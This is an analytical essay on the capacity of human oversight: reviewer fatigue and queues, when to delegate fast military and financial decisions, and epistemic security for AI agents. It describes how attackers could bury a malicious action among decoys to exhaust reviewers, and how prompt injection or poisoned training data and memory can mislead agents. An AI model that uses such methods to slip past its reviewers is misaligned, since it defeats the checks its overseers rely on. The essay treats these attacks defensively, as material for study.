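Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a person who tires. A guard program scores 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or releasing new software, and escalates those above a chosen level of risk. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first $N$ reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action on review number $n$ is

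$$r(n) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,(n - N)\bigr)$$

If $N$ is 25, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five from the 65th review onwards.

With that capacity, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The safest policy escalated 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. For a reviewer with a higher capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% when everything was escalated. Each additional request uses attention that a later, more dangerous one may need, so escalating more actions eventually reduces safety.

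Turan acknowledges that this peak follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas real reviewers can rest. The results don't support light oversight either, since the best policies still sent about two thirds of the actions to a person. That share partly reflects the test set, in which Turan labeled two thirds of the actions dangerous. In ordinary use, almost every command is harmless, so the best share would presumably be much smaller.

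In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. A guard that escalated 88% of harmless actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 decoys. A guard that escalated 26% of them blocked the attacker until about 100 decoys, but by 250 it did no better than the first guard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks meant to wear reviewers down this way.

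The reviewer in the second model never tires at all. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, she glances at each AI draft, estimates the probability $\pi$ that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if

$$\pi > \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

$K$ is the loss if an error escapes, and $\kappa$ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk. The value of the reviewer's time, $\theta$, depends on the queue, because each minute she spends on one draft delays every draft behind it. As the queue grows, $\theta$ rises, and she has to be more suspicious of a draft before she checks it.

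Bartolucci and Vivo work through an example in which drafts keep arriving at the same rate but more of them are risky. Careful checks then take up more of the reviewer's time, the queue lengthens, and the chance of error that triggers a careful check rises from about 11% to 33%. As a result, the reviewer no longer carefully checks a draft with a 25% chance of containing an error, even though errors have become more common.

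This reviewer is making the best use of too little time, although she looks complacent from outside. A shorter queue would change her behaviour, but a rest would not. An organisation should be able to distinguish congestion from fatigue in its logs, because fatigue makes reviews worse as a shift goes on, while congestion makes them worse whenever the queue is long, even at the start of a shift. The threshold also falls as $K$ rises, so a reviewer who understands that one missed case could kill someone will keep checking under pressure for longer. A hospital can also require a full check of its most dangerous category of case, rather than leaving this to her judgement, but the other cases will then wait longer.

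### Relieving the queue

Hiring is the obvious remedy, and the hospital's third officer shows how well it can work. It costs a salary and leaves each officer idle 44% of the time. That idle time keeps the waits short, though a manager looking for savings may see it as waste.

Hospitals can spend less on review by sharing reviewers. Two hospitals with 20 requests an hour each would need six officers if they worked separately. With a single queue, five could handle all 40 requests, and about 6% of cases would wait more than five minutes, compared with 8% with separate queues. However, the hospitals would lose some local knowledge. For example, an officer in another city is less likely to know that a nurse was covering for a colleague.

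Hiring cannot keep up for long if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year. Naito calculates that, at 30% annual growth, doubling an otherwise fixed staff postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. The calculation applies to institutions that anyone can send work to, such as the Japan Patent Office. Applications there in December 2025 were 2.7 times the previous month's, a jump that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital with a stable number of patients is in a better position, as is a company that decides how many agents to run, provided it checks its reviewer capacity before adding agents.

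Narrower escalation can achieve about as much as hiring. If the hospital's agent asked about only the ten most suspicious logins an hour, the average wait with two officers would be about one minute. But nobody would review the other ten, so this is safe only if the agent ranks the logins well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft told American officials that only actions with a higher impact or more uncertainty should go to human reviewers. People may disagree about which actions meet that standard. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe.

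Besanson also describes reducing requests by telling the agent about the limits, so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. In an overloaded system, halving the requests can help more than adding staff. Telling the agent about the limits also makes planning slower and more expensive, and an agent that knows about a €50,000 threshold might split one large order into two small ones.

Slower operation suits work that the organisation controls. Making a purchasing agent pause between orders gives managers time to review them and does the company little harm beyond the delay. It does not help with a theft or a bleeding patient, because those events continue while the software pauses. Naito's version limits how much work reviewers accept. A patent office might limit its examiners to 100 hours of review a week and carry unfinished applications over to the next. Every application then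 gets a proper examination, but the backlog keeps growing if too many arrive. Naito considers this better than hurried review because everyone can see a backlog and argue about who should go first. To limit the backlog, the office would make applicants who send many or very long applications wait longer, which is hardest on those with an urgent case.

If a class of actions is blocked, reviewers no longer get requests to approve them. The hospital could forbid its agent from ever disabling clinical accounts. No nurse would then lose access to a chart because of a false alarm, and the officers would have fewer cases to review. But a thief with a doctor's password could keep using the account until somebody noticed by other means. A block is easiest to justify when the action is rarely useful or people can do it themselves without much delay.

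The last remedy is to use AI to select what people review. Bollinger and colleagues propose this for analysts who watch public data for signs of AI systems operating outside human control. There is far too much material for people to read, so software would collect and sort it, and analysts would judge only what it flags. Bollinger and colleagues accept that this would make the analysis faster but less deep, and argue that no other approach could work at the necessary scale.

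Such a program adds capacity only if it saves more human time than people later spend fixing its mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo's figures for AI drafting show that waits can grow even then. A task takes one hour by hand. With AI, a person checks the draft in half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that takes another two hours and twenty minutes on average to fix. The mean time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait under their formula is 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. When the team is close to overload, with nine tasks arriving every ten hours, the shorter average task time matters more than the occasional long repair, and AI cuts the wait from almost five hours to about three.

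Naito objects that a program that checks other programs can also be wrong, so somebody has to check it too. Besanson would build most checks from fixed rules, because a second language model doubles the delay and is as unpredictable as the first. Fixed rules work well for checking the size of an order, but they cannot tell whether a login looks like a tired nurse's or a thief's.

A hospital can partly answer Naito by having people review a random sample of the cases that the program dismissed, though the sample must be large to be useful. If one in every hundred dismissed logins was a theft, the officers would have to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. The hospital can spread those hours over quiet shifts, which it could not do with live requests, but it has to repeat the review whenever the program or the thieves' methods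 change.

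## Decisions too fast for review: the case for delegation and the limits set in advance

Adding reviewers shortens a queue, but it doesn't help when one person needs longer to understand a case than the time available to intervene. A ship's radar may not detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile takes 83 seconds to reach the ship, and at 900 metres per second it takes 28. A crew that needs a minute to identify the missile and agree to fire has time to fire at the slower one but not the faster one.

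Cases like this support a general argument for letting machines act without approval:

1. Some threats develop faster than people can respond.
2. In a contest, the slower side loses.
3. A person who has to approve each action limits how fast a side can act.
4. So the approval step has to go.

An argument this broad would cover almost anything two rivals compete over. A more careful opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues for keeping people in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis, where judgement and context matter more than speed, and delegating only where the gap in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome. It also distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions, and contained effects from those that spread.

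The case for delegation is strongest for decisions that meet four requirements: the window is too short for review, waiting would do far more harm than a mistaken action, the machine can recognise the threat reliably, and a mistake would do only limited or reversible damage. Shooting at a missile over empty sea comes close to meeting all four, as does cutting an infected laptop off a network. The Patriot batteries of 2003 did not meet the last two, because their software mistook aircraft for missiles and shooting down an aircraft could not be undone.

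### How fast the threats are

For cyber defence, the article relies on the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by security researchers. It measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021 and below a month in 2025. In 2026 it fell below a week and then below a day, so a hospital that installs security updates once a month is too slow. The tracker's projection for 2028 is one minute.

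The clock records the first attack anywhere, though, and most organisations are not the first victim. A hospital could also move much faster without giving up the decision, by approving a rule in advance that sends every critical update straight to ten test computers, and to the rest after an hour without faults. That hour could catch a faulty update like the one the security company CrowdStrike sent out automatically in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many of them had to be repaired by hand.

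The window's length also depends partly on the defender. If an aircraft with radar spots the faster missile at 100 kilometres, the crew has 111 seconds instead of 28. Earlier warning is expensive and sometimes impossible, so some threats will still be too fast for people to respond to.

### Whether the slower side loses

Acting at the best moment can work better than acting first. Daniels (2021) argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that a side that rushes through its own loop can lose track of what its opponent is doing and miss the moment of greatest advantage. Suppose a company's security team finds an intruder on one server. If software locks the intruder out within a second, the intruder learns of the discovery and continues through two other entrances that the team hasn't found. If the team watches for a day first, it may find all three entrances and close them together. Attackers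 may also have to limit their speed to avoid detection, as Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

Speed is also a poor measure of success when both sides would lose from a fight. Daniels cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine-speed decisions led to faster escalation and weaker deterrence. The machines also responded less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. Because a wargame depends on its designers' assumptions, the result suggests how machine-speed decisions could make a conflict worse, but it doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

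The Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* warns that an attacker who takes over one networked machine may be able to take over every machine like it, whereas a soldier who turns traitor does local damage. Because of this risk, which comparisons of reaction times leave out, the article argues that armed forces should keep people who can navigate, communicate and fight without the network. It still accepts highly automated systems where speed is critical, so the dispute is mainly about how many tasks need that speed.

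None of this helps much against an incoming missile, because waiting brings no better moment to act and a ship that fires late is hit. The claim that the slower side loses is sound for a duel with one deadline, but it weakens as the contest gets longer and the aims more complicated.

### Whether approval sets the pace

Removing a person speeds up an operation only if everything else was waiting for that person. Lohn finds that single actions in cyber conflict are fast, but the higher levels of decision-making are slow. A network scan or a file transfer is already so quick that AI will hardly speed it up. AI can speed up slower technical work, such as finding a flaw or writing a patch. But choosing a target and weighing the likely side effects and political consequences involve many people with different and often unstated aims. Lohn doubts that even handing those decisions to superhuman machines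 would eliminate the delay, because somebody would still have to find out what the people wanted. If a cyber operation takes 30 days to prepare and ten minutes to approve, automating the approval saves about 0.02% of the time.

Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it, so a reviewer can be useful without repeating the machine's work. The hospital's security officer, for example, could phone the ward instead of repeating the agent's analysis of every login. This weakens the Cipher Brief article's argument that there is little point in using the machine if the reviewer repeats its work, and little point in having her if she doesn't. The argument does hold for a reviewer with a few seconds and no information of her own. For that case, the article sensibly recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until she can really review its decisions, or admitting that the decision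 is automatic and designing for it.

Governments may delegate even where they gain nothing by it. Lohn expects that fear of what an adversary might gain by delegating could do more to spread AI in operational and strategic decisions than real advances in capability. A small game shows how. Suppose each of two rivals scores the outcomes as follows: 4 if both keep human approval, 3 if it delegates alone, 2 if both delegate, and 1 if it alone keeps approval. Neither has anything to gain by delegating against a rival that holds back. If $p$ is the probability that the rival has delegated, the average scores are

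$$\text{keep approval: } 4-3p \qquad\qquad \text{delegate: } 3-p$$

Delegating scores higher once $p$ exceeds one half. Two governments that each think the other has probably delegated will therefore both delegate, and each will score 2 instead of 4. This result does not depend on better AI. Credible evidence that the rival still has people approving its actions would lower $p$, but such evidence is hard to provide because software is easy to change and hard to inspect.

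Speed therefore justifies delegating only a narrow class of decisions. In those cases nobody can approve the action at the time, but people can still decide beforehand what the machine may do.

### From a decision to a threshold

White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks armed forces are making this change without quite noticing it. He describes three stages in which the OODA loop collapses into "predict-act".

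In the first stage, observation and orientation merge into recognition. The F-35 fighter combines its radar, cameras and data links into a single picture on the pilot's visor, so the pilot sees a threat rather than raw signals. In the second stage, anticipation, software uses past movements, supply routes and terrain to forecast events, such as where an enemy will dig in several days from now. A person still decides in both stages. In the last stage, the system calculates one most likely outcome, gives it a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a preset threshold. White's examples include Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically tracks and fires at incoming missiles, and Ukrainian drones that complete an attack by themselves under heavy jamming.

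The person now chooses earlier, by setting the conditions for action, which puts that person over the loop. White calls this placing humans "before" the loop, and he wants commanders to treat it as a central part of their job.

White exaggerates somewhat when he describes the loop as straightened into a one-way arrow. Phalanx tracks its own rounds by radar and corrects its aim, so it has plenty of feedback, but it has no point at which a person could reconsider whether to fire at all. Readers who commented on the essay also objected that White starts from the four-step circle. In Boyd's 1995 sketch, orientation could already lead straight to action, and it kept changing with experience, whereas a fielded model's orientation may not change after its training ends.

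One of those readers makes this into a more serious objection. A confidence score, the comment argues, is "calcified history", because it contains the training data, the labels, the enemy behaviour that designers assumed and choices that institutions made years earlier. A hypothetical calculation shows how much this can matter. Engineers train a classifier on recorded radar tracks, half of them missiles and half aircraft. It gives a score of 95% to tracks of a kind that is 19 times as common among missiles as among aircraft (0.95 divided by 0.05). The ship then sails into a busy strait where one track in a thousand is a missile. For a track of that kind, the odds that it is a missile are now

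$$19 \times \frac{1}{999} \approx 0.019$$

or a probability of about 2%. The classifier still reports 95%, and a threshold of 90% still releases the gun.

Engineers can correct the score if they know how common missiles are in the strait, but nobody knows that in a crisis. The correction also fails if the enemy's new missile flies differently from the recorded ones. The reader recommends that people pause to ask whether a label is a fact or a probability, and what single sign would most change their assessment. Because 28 seconds is too short for that, people would have to ask those questions when they set the threshold, and again whenever the ship moves to different waters.

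### The Flash Crash

White warns that if two armed forces had such systems, the systems could trigger each other, and he compares this to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. He blames the crash on competing high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. In their joint findings, the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, also give those firms a large part in the crash, but their account begins with a much more ordinary program.

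At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, mostly to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200, because they were passing contracts on rather than keeping them. By then the standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price was falling steeply.

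At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, buyers returned, and after the pause the price steadied and began to recover.

Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms' own automatic stops withdrew their orders when prices moved too far. With few real orders left, some trades went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, as low as a cent and as high as $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Most prices had returned to reasonable levels by 3:00.

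The fund company's program limited its sales according to trading volume, which its designers used as a sign of how much the market could absorb. This was the wrong limit, because the program's own sales helped to inflate the volume. A minimum price or a minimum duration would have slowed it down. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size, in which the company also took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours. The Chicago exchange disputed how much weight the regulators put on that one seller. American authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of adding to the fall with large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

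### How halts and price bands work

The crash did not trigger the market-wide halt that existed in 2010, which required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. In 2012 the SEC approved tighter rules. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day.

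These halts are too blunt when only one share is trading abnormally, so the SEC also approved price bands. For example, a large company's shares might have been trading at about $40.

1. A computer averages the price of the trades over the past five minutes, which gives a reference price of $40.
2. It sets a band around that price. For a large company the band is 5% either way, so it runs from $38 to $42, and it moves as the average moves.
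3. No exchange may carry out a trade below $38 or above $42.
4. If the cheapest offer drops to $38 and nobody takes it, a 15-second countdown begins. If buyers take up the offers in that time, trading goes on as normal.
5. If they don't, trading in that share pauses on every exchange for five minutes.
6. The main exchange then collects orders and restarts trading with an auction at a single price.

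The band stops absurd trades immediately, without anyone having to judge them. The pause gives people time to look for news, correct a faulty program or decide that the shares are cheap.

A badly chosen limit can make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The limits were so close together that traders had a reason to sell as the fall approached 5%, before they were locked in. The rule closed the market on its first day and again three days later, that time within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended it the same week.

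### Why rivals can't simply copy this

White recommends "circuit-breakers" for military networks as well. They are feasible within one armed force, but most of the conditions that make a trading halt work are missing between two.

A stock market has a regulator that can bind everyone in it. When trading in a share is paused, it stops on all exchanges at once, so no firm loses by obeying. A country that paused its air defences alone could lose them. Exchanges also see every trade, whereas a government can't see whether its rival's software has stopped. Exchanges can cancel trades afterwards too, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

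Rivals can still limit their own systems. White proposes that automated systems switch to defensive or "silent standby" postures when their assessments are uncertain, which needs no agreement from the enemy. A country can also require human approval for weapons that could start an exchange and automate only those that intercept incoming fire. These steps make one side's machines less likely to set off the other's, but they don't create a five-second pause that stops everyone.

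### Setting the limits

People who delegate fast decisions need at least five things in place beforehand. The table gives hypothetical settings for the hospital's security agent and for an automatic gun on a ship.

| Element | Hospital's security agent | Ship's gun |
|---|---|---|
| Operating bounds | May disable individual accounts but never the emergency department's shared ones | May fire only at fast objects that are approaching the ship within a set sector |
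| Threshold | Higher for a surgeon on duty than for a clerk on leave | Near certainty in a peacetime strait; much lower under attack |
| Automatic stop | Five lockouts in an hour | A set number of rounds at any one target |
| Safe default | Block bulk copying but leave charts readable | Keep tracking and sound the alarm |
| Changing the limits | Two named managers, until the end of the shift | The captain, with an entry in the log |

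Operating bounds work best when they don't depend on the judgement they are supposed to limit. A rule that the gun may fire only at hostile objects adds no protection, because the same classifier determines what is hostile. Bounds on speed, direction and position rely more directly on radar measurements, so a slow airliner crossing the ship's path stays outside them even if the software misclassifies it as a missile.

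The threshold should vary with the stakes, and a short calculation shows how. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is a real threat, $M$ the harm if the gun ignores a real threat, and $F$ the harm if it fires at something harmless. Firing has the lower expected harm when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

In a declared battle with no civilian aircraft near, the captain might set $M$ at 100 and $F$ at 10, which gives a threshold of 9%. In a tense strait, where a mistake could kill airline passengers or start a war, $F$ might rise to 900 and the threshold to 90%. White likewise advises commanders, without using the formula, to demand near-certainty in a murky crisis and accept less in fast defensive fighting. The formula needs a true probability. The misleading 95% in the earlier example would pass both thresholds, although the real figure of 2% would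 pass neither.

An automatic stop should respond to the total effect of many actions, because each can look reasonable on its own. A safe default applies until someone answers, and it can be a partial measure. If the hospital's agent blocks only bulk copying, a thief can't take the database, and a nurse it wrongly suspects can still read her patients' charts.

### When stopping is safe and when it isn't

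Stopping is safe if nothing gets worse while the machine is idle. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders into the market while processing 212 customer orders. The software ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. An automatic stop would have delayed some customers' trades but harmed nobody. The SEC found that Knight had capital limits but had not connected them to any control that would block the orders.

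On 14 August 2003, automatic stops helped black out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Power lines have relays that protect equipment by disconnecting a line when readings suggest a fault. In Ohio, a relay misread a heavy load on a major line as a short circuit and disconnected it. The electricity shifted to other lines and overloaded them, so their relays disconnected them too. Each disconnection was sensible for its own line, but about 50 million people lost power. The American and Canadian investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have prevented the collapse. Planned, early cuts to some customers' supply are therefore a safer default for a power grid than disconnecting lines.

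A ship's automatic gun needs to keep operating when missiles are incoming, as a power grid does, but it should stop by default when there is no threat, as Knight's trading system should have. No single default suits both situations, so someone has to change the gun's setting when the threat changes.

### Who may change the limits

That makes the rules for changing limits as important as the limits themselves. People should be able to tighten limits quickly and alone, since a needless restriction usually does less harm than a needless shot. Widening them should require a second person, an expiry time and a new test. The underwater vehicle's engineers had skipped that test. The machine should not be able to change its own limits. Whoever changes a setting must also know what the change will do, as the loss of the F-18 showed.

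White proposes that special teams try to fool the force's own AI systems, and that staff be required at random times to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. These drills would help commanders see when a limit no longer fits and show whether anyone could still do the work without the machine.

The Cipher Brief article argues that when an operator can't meaningfully check a machine's choices, more of the blame for a mistake belongs to the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the machine could do. Blame can be assigned this way only if someone records who set each limit and why.

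### American policy on autonomous weapons

US policy rests on *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive from the Department of Defense (since renamed the Department of War). It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a 2018 US white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level suits every case. A captain who decides when to switch on an automatic gun may therefore be exercising enough judgement, even if nobody approves its shots. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

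The directive also contains several of the limits described above. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input again. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review, so the directive already incorporates the narrow form of the argument from speed. It does not cover cyberspace capabilities, although that argument is currently gaining the most support in cyber defence.

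On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition even if the person approved nothing in advance.

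Senator Gallego (2026) asked in June how the update would prevent friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved rules that would spell out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets. A House committee wants the directive to cover mission planning too, including the programs that propose targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Both are committee proposals and may not become law. The 2026 defence act, already in force, has a section on notifying Congress of waivers from the directive, listed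 in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, no American autonomous weapon is publicly known to use the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic considered its models too unreliable for such weapons and refused to allow that use. The Pentagon is nonetheless preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), schedules a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027.

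## Epistemic security: whether the whole system can still tell what is true

Limits that people set in advance depend on accurate information to work well. A captain can choose a sensible threshold for an automatic gun, and a commander can insist on approving every boarding of a foreign ship, but both will decide badly if the reports they receive are false.

Epistemic security is the capacity of a whole system of people and machines to form and keep reliable beliefs. It began as an idea about societies. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as how dependably a society can protect the ways it produces, spreads and judges reliable information. Seger and colleagues held workshops on invented but plausible crises, because a democracy facing something like a pandemic needs reliable information early enough to act together.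 The full report lists trends that weaken this ability, including closed communities that reject challenges to their views and technologies that make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

A hospital also produces, distributes and assesses information. A scanner and a program produce a reading, the records system distributes it, and a radiologist assesses it. A fault at any of these points can leave the emergency doctor with a false belief. Unlike a whole society, the hospital can decide who checks what and enforce it, but there are often only minutes to do the checking.

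### Accurate models and secure computers

Model accuracy describes only one component of the system. If a program reads 99% of head scans correctly but the records system attaches some of the readings to the wrong patients, doctors will believe false things even though the program is still 99% accurate. A mediocre program can do less damage than that if everyone knows it misses thin bleeds and checks for them independently. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), makes a similar distinction for public information, between the quality of content and the stability of the system through which a society knows things.

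Ordinary computer security protects data from people who want to read, change or block it. A digital signature can show that a report came from a particular analyst and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the analyst was right. A database with perfect access controls may contain an address ten years out of date. Conversely, a thief who copies patient records breaches the hospital's security without changing anything its doctors believe.

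The two kinds of security overlap when an attacker changes what a system takes to be true. AI agents make that overlap much larger.

### Agents that read what strangers write

An agent that searches the web, reads incoming email or uses other companies' tools takes in material that almost anyone could have written. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable, because the access to outside information that makes the agent useful also exposes it to attack.

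A language model makes the problem worse because it receives its instructions and the material it is meant to analyze as one stream of text, with no reliable way to mark which is which. Text inside a document can therefore act as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named this weakness "prompt injection" in 2022.

Raghavan and Schneier go through the OODA loop and find that corruption can enter at every part:

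- Observe: the agent usually cannot confirm where an input came from or whether somebody has tampered with it.
- Orient: somebody may have corrupted the model's training data, or the notes it works from, months before anyone uses it.
- Decide: a distorted objective can lead to a bad choice even when the information is good.
- Act: a tool may do something other than what its description promises, and the agent can check the form of a request much more easily than its effect.

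Each step relies on the ones before it, and the results feed into the next round. An agent with a memory can also carry a corrupted note from one session to the next. Deleting all its notes would remove the corruption, but also the context the agent needs.

An agent that perfectly interprets a false document will still reach a false conclusion. Developers who reduce hallucinations (statements a model makes up) therefore solve only part of the problem.

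Boyd advised pilots to get inside the adversary's loop. Raghavan and Schneier point out that an adversary who supplies an agent's observations is already inside the agent's loop, and that the agent gains nothing from acting quickly. Speed may even hurt: "The faster the loop, the less time for verification."

Their account of the past is less convincing. They write that traditional OODA analysis assumes trusted inputs, but Boyd's theory was largely about misleading an opponent, and Operation Bolo worked because North Vietnamese controllers trusted what their radar showed. Physical sensors can also mislead without an enemy. Interference between radars produced the false missile that led to the loss of the F-18. The difference now is that many more strangers can write to an agent's inputs, and can do so more easily.

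### "Fast, smart, secure"

Raghavan and Schneier sum up the designer's choice as "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and smart agent cannot verify its inputs. A smart and secure one checks everything slowly. A secure and fast one must have limited abilities. The argument has four premises:

1. A smart agent has to use sources that nobody has vetted.
2. It cannot reliably tell hostile material from legitimate material.
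3. Checking the material takes time that a fast agent does not have.
4. AI cannot do the checking, because it has the same weakness.

Whether an agent needs unvetted sources depends on its job. A research assistant on the open web needs them, but a program that proposes drug doses could reason very well from the patient's record and a reference book that pharmacists maintain. The word "smart" covers both how well a system reasons and how much of the world it reads, and many high-risk tasks need good reasoning more than wide reading. Vetted sources can still be wrong or out of date, but far fewer people can add to or change them.

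The case is stronger on recognising hostile material. Raghavan and Schneier think prompt injection may be unsolvable in today's language models, and they reject several proposed fixes. For example, they argue that using separate models doubles the places to attack. That is right if both models read the same text and can act on it, but a designer can restrict what one passes to the other. Suppose a model reads incoming invoices, and ordinary software lets it pass on only an amount, a date and a name from a list of known suppliers. A hostile invoice could still cause a wrong payment to a known supplier, but it could not make the company's payment software send out its customer list. This design partly confirms the trilemma, since it gains security by limiting the system. However, it limits only what the model passes on, so the model can still use all its ability to read the invoice.

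Checking takes time, but only some checks have to happen before the agent acts. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day, ten of which would lead to something irreversible, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking only those ten would take 50 minutes instead of the 83 hours needed to check them all, and it wouldn't delay the other 990. The company should identify the ten by the tool they require, such as one that deletes records, because a misled agent may describe its own request as harmless.

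The claim that AI cannot help with verification is the weakest of the four. Raghavan and Schneier argue that a system cannot be used to verify its own integrity if the check relies on the same corrupted mechanism. That is a good reason to distrust a model that checks itself, or one checked by a close copy that reads the same material. It doesn't apply to a program that compares a ship's declared cargo with photographs of the loading, because the photographs are different evidence.

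AI can also help a person check facts. An agent could search 400 pages of shipping documents and point to the line that names the cargo, which an officer could then read in the original within a minute. She would notice if the agent had picked the wrong line, but she would still depend on its search to find any line elsewhere that contradicts it.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, takes nearly the opposite view from Raghavan and Schneier. He accepts that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants governments to use the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight too. Both articles rely on reasoning about how the systems work rather than on experiments.

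The trilemma describes an agent that reads anything, may do anything and acts immediately, and it is a good warning against building one. Designers who restrict one of these properties for particular actions can often keep most of the other two.

### When a second check adds little

Whether one check improves on another depends on whether both fail on the same cases. Suppose an AI system errs on 5% of cases and a person reviews all of them. The share of errors that gets through is

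$$P(\text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses it, given that the AI is wrong})$$

In 10,000 cases the AI makes 500 errors. If the reviewer misses 10% of them, 50 get through, or 0.5% of all cases. If she defers to the AI and misses 60%, 300 get through, or 3%.

The same radiologist could produce both results. A hospital might test her on scans without the program's answer, find that she misses 10% of bleeds, and multiply 10% by 5%. That calculation assumes she does just as well when the program is wrong and its answer is on her screen. The hospital has to measure her miss rate under those conditions, because it can't infer it from how she does without the program.

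Researchers call it correlated error when two supposedly separate checks tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Automation bias is one cause. A shared source is another, and it can defeat a reviewer who never defers to anyone. Suppose five in every nine of the program's errors come from blurred images, which mislead her just as badly. She misses all of those and 10% of the rest:

$$\frac{5}{9} + \frac{4}{9}\times 0.10 = 0.60$$

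She again misses 60%, but now extra reviewers barely help. The table assumes that all the reviewers look at the same images and that each independently misses 10% of the errors in images that aren't blurred.

| Reviewers | Errors left out of 500, if all misses are independent | Errors left, if five in nine errors come from blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 300 |
| 2 | 5 | 280 |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 278 |

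A hospital with 300 errors left would do much better to get different evidence, such as a repeat scan. If the scan exposed 90% of those errors, 30 would remain. Likewise, the EU's requirement that two people confirm a face-recognition match protects the suspect far more if they don't both look at the same poor photograph.

The same calculation applies to organisations. Suppose a patient takes her scan to another hospital for a second opinion. If the hospitals use different programs that each err independently on 5% of scans, both will be wrong about 0.25% of the time. If they use the same program, both will be wrong 5% of the time, and the patient will probably take their agreement as confirmation.

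A hundred hospitals that share one program will make about as many errors as a hundred that use different programs of the same quality, but they will make them at the same time, perhaps all in the week after a faulty update. A regulator who compares the hospitals will therefore find that none stands out. Raghavan and Schneier warn that one corrupted item of training data could affect millions of applications in this way.

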